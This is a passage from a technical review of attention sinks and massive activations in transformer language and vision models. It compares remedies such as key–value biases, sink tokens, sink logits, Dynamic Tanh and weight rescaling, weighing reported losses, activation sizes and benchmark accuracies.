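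Su and colleagues write in their survey that training with this bias eliminates both massive activations and attention sinks. However, the sinks disappear only from the tokens in the text. The heads still put most of their attention on something uninformative, but it is now a separate parameter instead of the first token.

### What the 3.04 measures

The paper reports 3.04 as a perplexity, but it is almost certainly a validation loss. NanoGPT's code computes the loss, and Karpathy lists the losses of OpenAI's released GPT-2 models on a similar collection of web text. The loss is 3.12 for the smallest model (124 million parameters) and 2.54 for the largest (1.5 billion). A perplexity of 3.04 would mean a loss of 1.11, far lower than the largest GPT-2's. A loss of 3.04 corresponds to a perplexity of about 21, which is reasonable for a small model.

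The mistake affects the precision of the comparison between the three models, but not the comparison itself. Two losses that agree to two decimal places can still differ by up to 1% in perplexity.

The length of the training run is also unclear. Mingjie Sun et al. report a total of about 2 billion tokens, but at NanoGPT's default of 491,520 tokens per iteration, 50,000 iterations would use about 25 billion. The researchers may have used smaller batches, or the total may be wrong.

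In either case, the models had probably not finished improving. The paper describes their performance as equal "at convergence", but NanoGPT's default run lasts 600,000 iterations and reaches a loss of about 2.85. The three models were equal after 50,000 iterations, but a gap might appear with longer training.

### Why a sink token is not enough

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) proposed the learnable sink token in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, which also introduced the term "attention sink". They wanted models to process endless text while keeping only the keys and values of recent tokens in memory. Llama-2-13B's perplexity was 5,158 with only the latest 1,024 tokens kept, and 5.40 with the first four tokens kept as well. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

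Xiao and colleagues suspected that models spread the sink over several initial tokens because no single token starts every training text. To test this, they trained 160-million-parameter models with and without a sink token. The standard model had a perplexity of 18.49 when they kept one initial token in memory and 18.05 when they kept two. The other model reached 18.01 with the sink token as the only initial token kept. It also depended much more heavily on that token. With no initial tokens kept, its perplexity was 1,235, compared with 27.87 for the standard model.

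A sink token gives the heads a dedicated place to put their attention. Gu and colleagues found the same in their small models, where the sink followed a fixed token even when that token came second or third in every training text. But their model with a learnable sink token at the start still had massive activations in the sink token itself.

This is surprising if the purpose of massive activations is to provide a constant, because a sink token is already constant. It is the same token in every text and has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its hidden state at each layer is the same in every text, as are the keys and values that heads compute from it.

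Two differences between a sink token and a key–value bias could explain this. First, a key–value bias lets each head learn its own key and value directly. With a sink token, every head in a layer computes them from the same hidden state, using the same matrices it uses for ordinary tokens. An extreme hidden state may be an easy way to make the sink's keys stand out and its values small.

The other difference is that attention to a sink token sends gradients back through that token's hidden state into all the earlier layers. The gradients for $k'$ and $v'$ stop at those vectors, which are parameters rather than outputs of an earlier layer. If massive activations are a response to gradients that accumulate at the sink, as Chen and colleagues argue, models with a sink token should still have them and models with a key–value bias should not. The experiments matched both predictions, but none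 of them changed one difference while holding the other fixed.

Vision transformers with register tokens, which are extra learned tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image, show a similar pattern. In the largest DINOv2 model with four registers, Mingjie Sun et al. found massive activations only in the third register, which also received most of the attention they examined in the last layer. They replaced all the register features at every layer with their averages over 10,000 images. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, stayed at 87.0%, and in three smaller models it changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. The fixed registers give the attention heads constant keys and values, as a key–value bias does.

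### Biases that fail

Mingjie Sun et al. also tried simpler ways to add a bias to GPT-2. The most direct is to add a learned vector to the output of each head, with no key:

$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j + v'$$

If heads just needed a constant to add, this should have been enough. Massive activations formed anyway.

There was already good reason to expect this. According to Karpathy's code, GPT-2 has bias terms in its linear layers, including the layer that combines the heads' outputs. That layer's bias adds a constant vector to the output of every attention block. Adding a fixed vector to each head's output can't do more than this, because the combining layer turns those vectors into one constant vector too. The released GPT-2 could therefore always add a constant, yet it still has massive activations at the first token.

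Another version added one extra dimension to the queries and keys. It has learned numbers $q'_i$ and $k'_j$ for each position, which change the score to

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j + q'_i k'_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A head could use this to give the first position a high score whatever the first token is, and so have a sink without a constant key. But its attention would still go to a real token, whose value depends on which token it is. Massive activations also formed in this version, possibly because they help control the sink's value as well as attract attention to it.

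A version with both $k'$ and $v'$ fixed at zero also failed to remove massive activations. Of the designs that Mingjie Sun et al. tried, only the full key–value bias worked, but they did not test a learned key without a learned value.

### A key without a value

Gu and colleagues ran that test on models that followed the Llama design. Each model had 10 layers, 8 heads per layer, and about 60 million parameters, not counting the ones that convert between tokens and vectors. They trained each model for 20,000 steps on 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. In the table, the key bias is a learned $k'$ with $v'$ fixed at zero, and the value bias is a learned vector added to the head's output, as in the failed GPT-2 version.

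| Design | Sink ratio, added token or bias | Sink ratio, first token of the text | Validation loss | Massive activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | – | 18.18% | 3.73 | Yes |
| Sink token | 74.12% | 0.00% | 3.72 | Yes |
| Key–value bias | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 | No |
| Key bias | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 | No |
| Value bias | – | 17.53% | 3.73 | Yes |

(Gu and colleagues judged massive activations by comparing the length of the first token's hidden state with the average length of the others, not by the size of single values.)

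The key bias had all the effects of the key–value bias, even though it can't add a constant. The value bias, which can only add a constant, changed almost nothing. This is strong evidence against the original reason for trying the key–value bias, which was the idea that massive activations in these models exist to give heads a constant to add.

The result doesn't settle what they are for, because all the other accounts predicted that a key bias would work.

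Sinks also became more common, with about 73% of heads having one on the key or key–value bias, compared with 18% on the first token in the standard model. Perhaps many heads in small models would benefit from a sink but can't easily form one on a real token. If so, the benefit is small, because the loss fell by only 0.01.

The learned key $k'$ can attract attention even when only one of its 96 numbers is learnable. When Gu and colleagues fixed the other numbers at zero, 32.18% of heads had a sink on the bias and 4.74% had one on the first token. With 64 learnable numbers, these figures were 69.19% and 0.04%. One number is probably enough to attract attention because the queries can learn to be large in that dimension. This result also fits the finding that natural sink keys occupy only one or two dimensions.

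### How to bring the massive activations back

Gu and colleagues then made the key bias progressively less useful. They kept the learned key but fixed its value at a nonzero vector, and made that vector longer from one model to the next.

| Length of the fixed value | Sink ratio, bias | Sink ratio, first token | Validation loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| 1 | 70.03% | 0.06% | 3.72 |
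| 5 | 44.43% | 3.71% | 3.72 |
| 20 | 1.51% | 25.88% | 3.71 |

As the fixed value vector became longer, the sink moved back to the first token and massive activations reappeared. The same happened when the vector pointed in a different direction. At length 20 in that direction, the sink ratio was zero for the bias and 11.21% for the first token, and the loss was 3.73.

By this formula, a head that puts 87% of its attention on a bias whose value has length 20 adds a vector of length 17.4 to its output, whether or not that vector is useful. The head can no longer do nothing by attending to the bias. The first token becomes the better option again because training can make its value small.

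This experiment is more informative than comparing a model with a bias to one without, because all the models in the table have the same architecture and number of learnable parameters and differ only in the length of one fixed vector. An extra place to put attention is not enough to prevent massive activations. Attending to it must also have little effect on the output, or an effect that the head can learn.

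The loss hardly changed across the table, so a model of this size predicts text about equally well whether its attention sink is an explicit parameter or a token with massive activations.

Sharing the bias between heads also weakened it. When all the heads in a layer used the same $k'$ and $v'$, the sink ratio fell from 72.76% to 56.61% for the bias and rose from 0.04% to 12.44% for the first token. Sharing a key bias, whose value is fixed at zero, had much less effect, with sink ratios of 68.31% for the bias and 0.23% for the first token. This is probably because a value of zero suits every head, while a learned value that suits one head may interfere with another. That explanation assumes training failed to set the shared value to zero, which would have avoided the problem.

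### What "same performance" meant

Each group compared models of one small size only by their average error in predicting the next token, and neither tested these designs on downstream tasks. Mingjie Sun et al. say they used only a small GPT-2 because their computing resources were limited, and they left the effect on training stability to future work. Gu and colleagues say it remains unclear whether attention sinks help with downstream tasks.

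Within those limits, the losses of 3.72 and 3.73 were very close, equivalent to perplexities of about 41.3 and 41.7. The choice of bias affected the loss less than the learning rate did. In the same setup, doubling the standard model's learning rate lowered its loss to 3.70, and halving it raised the loss to 3.78. Gu and colleagues report one loss per design, without an estimate of variation between runs, so the 0.01 difference isn't good evidence that a key–value bias improves a model.

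Small models are also an easy test. Only 18% of the heads in Gu and colleagues' standard model had a sink, compared with 92% in LLaMA2-7B. The deletion tests showed that the released GPT-2 barely depends on its massive activations even after training with them, so it is not very surprising that a model like this can learn to work without them. A model like Mistral-7B, which the same deletion ruined, would be a much better test of whether training without massive activations hurts performance.

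Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the model's sink to the interaction between a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward block's effect on the position information, and the structure of the matrix that produces the keys. GPT-2 also differs from Llama models in how it represents position. It adds a learned vector for each position to the token's initial hidden state, while Llama models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position.

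Gu and colleagues showed how much the position vectors matter by giving GPT2-XL texts consisting of one repeated token and swapping the position vectors of the first and fifth positions. The sink ratio of the first token fell from 62.28% to 1.44%, and that of the fifth rose to 57.63%. The Mistral and LLaMA models have no position vectors to distinguish the repeated tokens, so their sinks disappear on such texts.

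A remedy that works in GPT-2 might therefore fail in a model whose sink forms differently. The bias did work in Gu and colleagues' own models, which follow the Llama design. However, when Owen and colleagues later trained larger models with a key–value bias, it reduced the massive activations in GPT-2 but not in a Llama model with one billion parameters.

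## Does the key–value bias hold up in a larger model and on downstream tasks?

The evidence so far suggests that the key–value bias does not hold up on its own. Owen and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model with the bias, and its largest activation was about as large as the standard model's. Its mean accuracy on seven tasks was 0.7 points lower, which could be chance, but the 2.2-point drop on one of them, HellaSwag, probably isn't. Combining the bias with a method that limits the size of the weights worked much better. There appears to be no published test of a key–value bias in a language model with more than one billion parameters.

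### GPT-2 and a Llama-style model, trained from scratch

The original experiment covered only GPT-2 and compared models only by validation loss. Owen and colleagues trained two kinds of model with and without the bias, and scored them on downstream tasks:

- a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, on 50 billion tokens of educational web text
- a Llama-style model with one billion parameters, 16 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, on 100 billion tokens of web text, synthetic textbooks and Python code.

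They placed a BOS token before every document in both cases.

In GPT-2, the bias greatly reduced the largest activations, as in the original experiment. However, the model with the bias scored lower throughout training on HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most plausible of four endings for a short passage. The researchers plot this gap but don't give numbers. Its persistence adds less evidence than it seems to, because every point on the curve comes from the same two training runs, and a run that falls behind early by bad luck can stay behind.

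In the one-billion-parameter model, the bias didn't reduce the largest activation at all. It was 1,416 without the bias and 1,512 with it.

In the standard GPT-2, attention concentrated on the BOS token from layer 3, one layer after massive activations appeared. With the bias, much of that attention went to the bias instead, across the layers. In the larger model, the bias attracted most of the attention only from layer 3 to layer 6, after which attention returned to the BOS token.

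Owen and colleagues don't explain the return. One possibility comes from the experiment in which Gu and colleagues fixed the bias's value at longer and longer vectors until the sink moved back to the first token. If the learned values in the larger model's later layers were long, or otherwise hard for the rest of the model to cancel, attention there could have shifted to the BOS token for the same reason. Measuring those values would test this. Another possibility is that once an early layer has given the BOS token massive activations, every later head can use that token as a constant without learning its own. But that wouldn't explain why the early layer still created the massive activations.

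### Target Variance Rescaling

Owen and colleagues also tried two remedies that don't change the attention formula. The first, Target Variance Rescaling, comes from Owen, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Variance Control via Weight Rescaling in LLM Pre-training*. A model's weights tend to spread out during training, and weight decay only partly prevents this. After every billion tokens, the method resets the spread of each weight matrix $W$:

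$$W \leftarrow \frac{W - \mu}{\sigma}\,\sigma_{\text{target}} + \mu$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the matrix's entries, and $\sigma_{\text{target}}$ is 0.01 in the main experiments. If a matrix has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02, the method halves every entry.

This strongly affects the feed-forward blocks that create massive activations. For the tokens that develop them, a block's output is roughly proportional to the product of three weight matrices. Normalization keeps the block's input at the same size, so halving all three matrices cuts the output to about an eighth.

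However, the method also shrinks ordinary activations. In the one-billion-parameter model, the largest activation fell from 1,416 to 235, but the median also fell, from 0.8 to 0.2. The next block normalizes the hidden state, so shrinking it uniformly would not change that block's input. Relative to the median, the largest activation fell by only about a third.

### Dynamic Tanh

The second remedy replaces the normalization layers. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) introduced Dynamic Tanh, which applies the same function separately to each number $x$ in the hidden state:

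$$\text{DyT}(x) = \gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

The model learns $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The tanh function is close to $x$ for small inputs and stays between −1 and 1. With $\alpha = 1$, it turns 2,600 into 1 and 0.2 into 0.197, whereas RMSNorm turned the same 0.2 into 0.004 in the earlier example. With Dynamic Tanh, a huge activation can't suppress the rest of the hidden state, so it can't make different tokens look alike.

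The largest activation in the one-billion-parameter model was only 47 with Dynamic Tanh. Attention still concentrated on a few tokens, though less strongly. Shangwen Sun et al. later found the same combination of small activations and attention sinks at seven billion parameters.

A rescaled Gaussian cumulative distribution function may work better than tanh as a replacement for normalization. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that it outperformed both Dynamic Tanh and standard normalization in vision, speech and DNA modeling.

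### The results

This table gives the activation sizes and mean accuracy for the one-billion-parameter model. The ratio is the largest activation divided by the median, and the last column shows whether Owen and colleagues judged that the design removes massive activations.

| Design | Largest activation | Median | Ratio | Mean accuracy | Removed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 1,416 | 0.8 | 1,770 | 50.3% | No |
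| Key–value bias | 1,512 | 3.1 | 488 | 49.6% | No |
| Dynamic Tanh | 47 | 1.8 | 26 | 49.9% | Yes |
| Rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 1,175 | 52.5% | Partly |
| Key–value bias and rescaling | 158 | 0.7 | 226 | 52.0% | Yes |
| Dynamic Tanh and rescaling | 45 | 1.3 | 35 | 50.3% | Yes |

The mean covers seven tasks: HellaSwag; PIQA, SIQA and WinoGrande, which test common sense; TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge; and the easy and challenging parts of ARC, a set of school science questions.

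| Task | Standard | Key–value bias | Dynamic Tanh | Rescaling | Key–value bias and rescaling | Dynamic Tanh and rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | 52.5 | 50.3 | 50.7 | 55.1 | 54.8 | 50.9 |
| PIQA | 71.2 | 71.5 | 71.2 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 70.9 |
| SIQA | 40.1 | 41.3 | 40.0 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 41.7 |
| WinoGrande | 53.6 | 53.6 | 51.3 | 57.0 | 57.9 | 51.7 |
| TriviaQA | 39.2 | 35.5 | 39.8 | 38.9 | 37.9 | 40.1 |
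| ARC easy | 61.8 | 62.6 | 63.0 | 64.3 | 62.4 | 61.7 |
| ARC challenge | 33.9 | 32.3 | 33.0 | 36.1 | 36.3 | 34.8 |

### Did the bias fail to remove massive activations?

By the definition that Owen and colleagues adopt, the key–value bias alone should have counted as a success, because its ratio was 488, below the threshold of 1,000. They count the bias combined with rescaling as a success because its ratio is also below 1,000, even though its largest activation, like that of the bias alone, is above 100.

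Their verdict still seems right in substance. The ratio fell because the median rose from 0.8 to 3.1, while the largest activation stayed about the same. An activation of 1,512 is as hard to store at low precision as one of 1,416.

An activation of 1,512 would also have nearly the same effect on normalization as the largest activation in the standard model. If the other 2,047 activations in a token's hidden state follow a bell curve with a median magnitude of 3.1, the large one makes up about 98% of the squared length, compared with 99.9% in the standard model. Two such tokens would still be almost identical after normalization. With rescaling added, the share is about 92%, so the largest activation would still dominate the normalized vector.

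These estimates depend on medians that are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't say which layer they came from. Ordinary activations usually grow with depth in a pre-norm model, since each block adds to the hidden state. If the two medians came from different layers, much of the difference between 0.8 and 3.1 might be due to depth rather than the bias. Because of rounding, a median reported as 0.2 could also be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25, which puts the ratio for rescaling alone between 940 and 1,567. The researchers say it remained above 1,000.

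### Which differences in accuracy are real?

A test with a limited number of questions measures accuracy imprecisely. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ questions, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The key–value bias lowered the HellaSwag score by 2.2 points, about three times the standard error of the difference between two models. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so the standard error is about 0.5 points for each score and 0.7 points for the difference, or less if the models tend to get the same questions right. ARC-Challenge has only about 1,200 questions, so its 1.6-point drop is well within the error.

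The mean score over all seven tasks was 0.7 points lower with the key–value bias, which is weak evidence of harm because the standard error of such a difference is about 0.6 points. Three scores fell, three rose and one stayed the same. TriviaQA accounts for most of the drop in the mean, and without that task the gap is about 0.2 points.

Besides the error from the limited number of questions, training the same design again from different random starting weights changes the scores slightly. Owen and colleagues report one run per design, so their results don't show how large this variation is.

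Their earlier paper gives a rough idea. The scores of the standard and rescaling designs match two of its runs exactly, so the researchers evidently reused them. Owen and colleagues trained more than 20 models of this kind there, with different starting weights and rescaling targets. Five of them, including the standard model in the table, used no rescaling during training and differed only in the overall size of their starting weights. (All five had smaller starting weights in deeper layers.) Their scores were:

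- 50.3% to 51.5% for the mean of the seven tasks
- 52.2% to 53.3% for HellaSwag
- 37.8% to 39.2% for TriviaQA.

The spread in the mean is 1.2 points, larger than the 0.7-point drop with the key–value bias. But the model with the bias scored below all five on HellaSwag (50.3%) and TriviaQA (35.5%). Both drops are probably real, although the TriviaQA drop looks larger because the standard model had the highest score of the five on that task.

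The same runs make the benefit of rescaling look less certain. The standard model in the table had the lowest mean of the five. Rescaling from its starting weights raised the mean by about two points with each of four targets. With slightly larger starting weights, the mean was 51.5% without rescaling and 51.4% to 52.0% with four targets. The 52.5% in the table is also the best result of all settings tried, so some of the gain may be luck.

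Adding the key–value bias to rescaling lowered the mean from 52.5% to 52.0% and HellaSwag from 55.1% to 54.8%, both within the sampling error. So the bias doesn't always reduce HellaSwag scores, and a model can include the bias without a clear loss of accuracy. The combination's 1.7-point lead over the standard model comes from the rescaling.

Dynamic Tanh worked well only with larger starting weights, so it should be compared with an ordinary model that also started with them. That model had a mean of 50.7%, against 49.9% for Dynamic Tanh. Adding rescaling raised Dynamic Tanh's mean to 50.3%. Owen and colleagues describe this as a recovery, but a change of 0.4 points is too small to establish one.

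### Why did the bias work in smaller models?

Gu and colleagues used nearly the same design at 60 million parameters and found no massive activations with a key–value bias, so the larger model's design can't be the whole explanation. The table compares their model with the two that Owen and colleagues trained.

| | Small Llama-style model | GPT-2 | Larger Llama-style model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
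| Parameters | 60 million | 124 million | 1 billion |
| Feed-forward block | Gated (SwiGLU) | Ungated (GELU) | Gated (SwiGLU) |
| Normalization | RMSNorm | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
| Position information | Rotated queries and keys | Learned vectors | Rotated queries and keys |
| Training tokens, counting repeats | About 20 billion | 50 billion | 100 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | About 330 | About 400 | About 100 |
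| Largest activations with the bias | Not massive | Much smaller | Not smaller |

Both Llama-style models use the same feed-forward block, normalization and position information, so none of these is enough to make the bias fail. Shangwen Sun et al. also found that replacing the SwiGLU block with an ungated GELU block makes little difference to the size of massive activations in a standard model. At seven billion parameters, the largest activation was 3,818 with SwiGLU and 3,369 with GELU.

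The BOS token alone isn't enough to cause the failure either, because GPT-2 was also trained with one. But it might cause the failure in a Llama-style model, where attention did eventually return to the BOS token. Gu and colleagues measured sinks on texts without a BOS token, so training their small model with one before every document would test this with little compute.

Position information could still matter in GPT-2, whose sink depends partly on its learned position vectors. The released GPT-2's sink also depends on a bias in the queries. The GPT-2 that Owen and colleagues trained had no bias terms in its linear layers, so its sink must have formed somewhat differently. Ran-Milo and colleagues concluded that sinks must form through different mechanisms in different architectures.

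The larger model trained on the most tokens in total but the fewest per parameter. If longer training causes massive activations to return, the total must matter more than the amount per parameter. Size itself may also matter. When Gu and colleagues scaled their standard design to one billion parameters, the sink ratio rose from 18% to 45%, but they didn't train a model of that size with a key–value bias. The larger model also differed in its starting weights, which were unusually small, especially in its deeper layers.

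The groups' different measures of massive activations don't seem to explain the conflict. Gu and colleagues used the relative length of the first token's hidden state. By the same bell-curve estimate as before, this would be about 26 for the standard one-billion-parameter model and 7 for the one with the bias, so the first token would still stand out clearly despite the reduction.

### Loss and downstream accuracy

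The results also conflict on performance. Both earlier experiments found equal or almost equal validation losses, while Owen and colleagues found lower HellaSwag scores with the bias. They conclude that validation loss alone is not a sufficient measure, but they report no losses for these models. The models with the bias may also have had a higher loss. If so, loss and accuracy would agree, and the higher loss would conflict with the earlier experiments.

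Models with similar loss can differ in accuracy. Validation loss averages over every token in a text, including many that are easy to predict. A HellaSwag score depends only on which of four endings the model scores as most likely, so a small change in a few probabilities can change the answer. In Owen and colleagues' earlier paper, two ways of setting the starting weights produced no significant difference in training loss, but mean accuracy was 49.9% with one and 50.7% with the other, and HellaSwag scores were 50.8% and 52.5%. There was again only one run of each, but the HellaSwag gap is more than twice its standard error.

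A fair test would report both loss and downstream accuracy for the same models, with several runs of each.

### A vision model with seven billion parameters

The largest published test of a key–value bias seems to be in a vision model. In vision transformers, the tokens are small patches of the image, and some patches, usually in plain background areas, develop hidden states with much larger norms than the others. *DINOv3* (2025) describes an image model with seven billion parameters, whose developers compared several remedies for this problem in training runs of 150,000 steps.

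The key–value bias reduced the number of these patches, but only the four register tokens eliminated them. Accuracy on ImageNet was 86.5% with the bias, 86.6% with registers and 86.4% with neither. On ADE20k, which tests how well a model labels every part of an image, the scores were 52.7, 53.0 and 53.2, in the same order. The developers chose registers for the final model.

They also tried a learned vector added to the attention output, with no key. In language models, this had failed to remove massive activations. Here it removed the clear outliers but increased the norms of the hidden states in general. It also had the lowest scores, at 86.3% and 52.2.

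The bias did somewhat better in a smaller vision model. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) compares versions of DINOv2's ViT-L, which has about 300 million parameters. The version with the key–value bias matched or beat the one without any remedy on seven of eight tests and was worse only at estimating depth in street scenes. It scored 85.4% against 85.3% on ImageNet, and 46.2 against 45.7 on ADE20k.

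The bias has worked less well in the larger models in both language and vision. But image models differ from language models in many ways, including that every patch can attend to every other patch, so the result from the seven-billion-parameter image model is weak evidence of how well the bias would work in a language model of that size.

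## Is one extra number in the softmax enough?

The simplest way to let an attention head do nothing is to add one number to the denominator of the softmax. In small models, this removes most of the attention on the first token without making predictions worse. It is much less reliable at preventing massive activations. They still formed in a GPT-2 trained with a fixed extra number, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which learns one number per head, has an activation of 43,008.

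### From a learned key to a single number

With a sink logit, a head's attention weights are

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_m}}$$

where $b$ is a number that each head learns. The weights sum to less than one, and the missing share goes to nothing. Miller's version fixes $b$ at zero, so the extra term is 1.

Miller's formula and the sink logit are both restricted forms of the key–value bias. If $k'$ and $v'$ are both zero, the extra key's score is zero and its value adds nothing, which is exactly Miller's formula, as Mingjie Sun et al. point out. The sink logit also has a value of zero, but its score can be any number, as long as it is the same for every query.

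*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) builds the sink logit from an extra key that is scored like any other. Every query gets one more coordinate, always equal to $\sqrt{d}$. The extra key has $b$ in that coordinate and 0 in the others, while the real keys have 0 in the new coordinate. Dividing the dot product by $\sqrt{d}$ then gives the extra key a score of $b$ for every query.

### The effect of context length

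A fixed extra term matters less in a long text, because every token adds to the rest of the denominator. Suppose no token is relevant and each has a score of −2. Since $e^{-2}$ is 0.135, three such tokens add 0.41 to the denominator, and Miller's extra 1 gets 1/1.41, or 71% of the weight. A thousand of them add 135, so the extra 1 gets only 0.7% and the head is again averaging irrelevant tokens.

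If $n$ tokens all have the score $s$, the share $p$ that goes to nothing satisfies

$$s = b - \ln n - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The table applies this to Miller's version, where $b = 0$. The lengths of 128 and 131,072 tokens are the two attention spans in gpt-oss.

| Irrelevant tokens | Share to nothing if they score −2 | Score needed for 90% to nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 71% | −3.3 |
| 128 | 5.5% | −7.0 |
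| 1,000 | 0.7% | −9.1 |
| 131,072 | 0.006% | −14.0 |

A head can learn scores of −9, but it needs queries or keys with large norms to do so, and it must still score relevant tokens well above −9.

A learned $b$ removes the need for such low scores. With $b = 7.1$ and a thousand tokens at −2, 90% of the attention weight goes to no token, and a relevant token needs a score above about 7 to take most of that weight. The same $b$ also works for shorter texts, where that share is even larger, but not for much longer ones. At 100,000 tokens, the share falls to 8%.

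A learned $b$ is still the same for every query. Suppose a head should contribute nothing to one token but give another the average of all thousand tokens, and every score is −2 for both. With $b = 7.1$, both receive a tenth of the average. A key bias has a score that depends on the query, so it could be 7.1 for the first token and −2 for the second, which would then receive 99.9% of the average.

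The head could work around this by having the second query raise its scores with all the real tokens at once, provided their keys have some direction in common. This works because, with a sink logit, adding the same amount to all of a query's scores changes how much weight goes to the text. It is less direct than using a learned key, and it relies on the same queries and keys that the head needs for its ordinary work.

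### A fixed 1 and a different optimizer

Miller's formula did not prevent massive activations in the GPT-2 experiments by Mingjie Sun et al. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested the same formula in more detail. It trained GPT-2 models with 60 million to 1.4 billion parameters and a Llama-2-style model with 130 million, all on web text cut into sequences of 256 tokens.

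One measure of outliers was kurtosis, the average fourth power of the values' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve, and when one value dominates a hidden state, it is close to the number of dimensions, which is 768 in both models below.

The table also includes OrthoAdam, an optimizer that Kaul and colleagues designed. The first-token attention column gives the share of queries, across heads, that attend to the first token more than to any other. The activation and kurtosis figures are averages over layers, with the first token before the slash and all other tokens after it.

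| Model and change | Perplexity | First-token attention | Largest activation | Kurtosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 130M: none | 22.9 | 53% | 7,018 / 1,015 | 515 / 142 |
| Extra 1 | 22.7 | 2% | 1,134 / 968 | 175 / 144 |
| OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 42% | 4,285 / 433 | 446 / 20 |
| Both | 22.8 | 2% | 318 / 262 | 10 / 7 |
| Llama-2 style, 130M: none | 17.4 | 11% | 4,623 / 1,627 | 435 / 170 |
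| Extra 1 | 17.2 | 2% | 1,340 / 1,230 | 208 / 181 |
| OrthoAdam | 17.4 | 10% | 4,686 / 1,629 | 436 / 170 |
| Both | 17.3 | 2% | 161 / 157 | 4 / 7 |

The extra 1 almost eliminated the attention sink, and it changed the activations more than you would expect from the remaining kurtosis. The first token's largest activation was seven times that of the other tokens in the standard GPT-2, but only 17% larger with the extra 1. The large values that remained occurred at tokens throughout the text, like the outlier features described earlier. It is unclear whether any of them still counted as massive, because that depends on the median.

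Kaul and colleagues blame the remaining outliers on Adam, the usual optimizer. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and of its square, then divides the first by the square root of the second. It does this separately for every parameter, so it treats the individual feature dimensions as special directions. OrthoAdam first multiplies the gradient $g$ by a fixed random rotation $Q$, computes Adam's step from the rotated gradient, and rotates the step back:

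$$\text{step} = Q^\top \, \text{Adam}(Qg)$$

Large updates then have no particular reason to line up with one feature dimension.

Kaul and colleagues' own results don't fit well with their conclusion that attention sinks and outliers are unrelated and need separate remedies. In shorter training runs of the 130-million-parameter GPT-2, the extra 1 and OrthoAdam together brought kurtosis down to 3.0. Removing the extra 1 while keeping OrthoAdam raised it to 323. The low kurtosis also depended on an unusual normalization with one learned scale for the whole hidden state. With the usual separate scale for each dimension, kurtosis was 381, probably because those scales single out dimensions again.

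In the full runs, the combination matched the standard design's perplexity at every size. In the 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2, it lowered the first token's kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 and its largest activation from 56,798 to 182. The largest activation is still above 100, but a kurtosis this low means that the ordinary values are large too, so it is far below 1,000 times the median.

Combining the extra 1 with OrthoAdam made a large difference when Kaul and colleagues quantized the models, which means storing their numbers with fewer bits. The table gives perplexities for the standard design and for this combination. In the 8-bit test, each linear layer has one scale for its weights, one for its inputs and one for its outputs. The 4-bit test quantizes only the weights.

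| Model | Standard: full | 8-bit | 4-bit | Combination: full | 8-bit | 4-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 60M | 31.9 | 43.5 | 68.5 | 31.8 | 32.3 | 33.9 |
| GPT-2, 130M | 22.9 | 46.5 | 680 | 22.8 | 23.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-2, 350M | 16.4 | 52.5 | 118,507 | 16.3 | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| GPT-2, 1.4B | 13.4 | 45.1 | 3,578 | 13.3 | 13.5 | 13.6 |
| Llama-2 style, 130M | 17.4 | 43.6 | 21.5 | 17.3 | 20.9 | 19.7 |

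The 8-bit and 4-bit methods here are deliberately basic, so the standard models would lose less in practice than these results suggest. Kaul and colleagues also quantized only these two designs, so we can't tell how much the extra 1 would help on its own. A sequence of 256 tokens is also an easy setting for a fixed 1. By the formula above, 256 irrelevant tokens need scores of about −7.7 for the extra 1 to take 90% of the attention weight, while 131,072 need scores of about −14.0.

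### What a learned sink logit does to quality

Wang compared models with and without a sink logit at four sizes, training each design three times. Each pair of runs had the same starting weights and order of training data, which removes much of the random variation. The table gives the average reduction in validation loss with its standard error.

| Parameters, without embeddings | Training tokens | Standard loss | Reduction with sink logit |
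| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | 0.2 billion | 4.212 | 0.0185 ± 0.0033 |
| 50 million | 0.95 billion | 3.540 | 0.0068 ± 0.0003 |
| 124 million | 1.6 billion | 3.371 | 0.0052 ± 0.0025 |
| 350 million | 5.8 billion | 3.029 | 0.0103 ± 0.0084 |

The loss was lower with the sink logit in all 12 pairs of runs, so the benefit is probably real, but it is small. At 350 million parameters, the three reductions were 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026. Their average, 0.0103, lowers perplexity by 1%, and most of it comes from one pair.

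At 10 million parameters, Wang also tried Miller's fixed 1, which reduced the loss by 0.0160. Learning $b$ therefore added little, though the context was only 512 tokens, so there was little to fix. A learnable sink token reduced the loss by 0.0025, which is within the error.

Downstream accuracy barely changed. At 124 million parameters, the model with the sink logit scored 32.5% on HellaSwag and the standard model scored 32.3%. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, the scores were 17.9% and 18.2%. Both differences are within the variation between runs. But models this small get few questions right, so a modest effect could easily go undetected.

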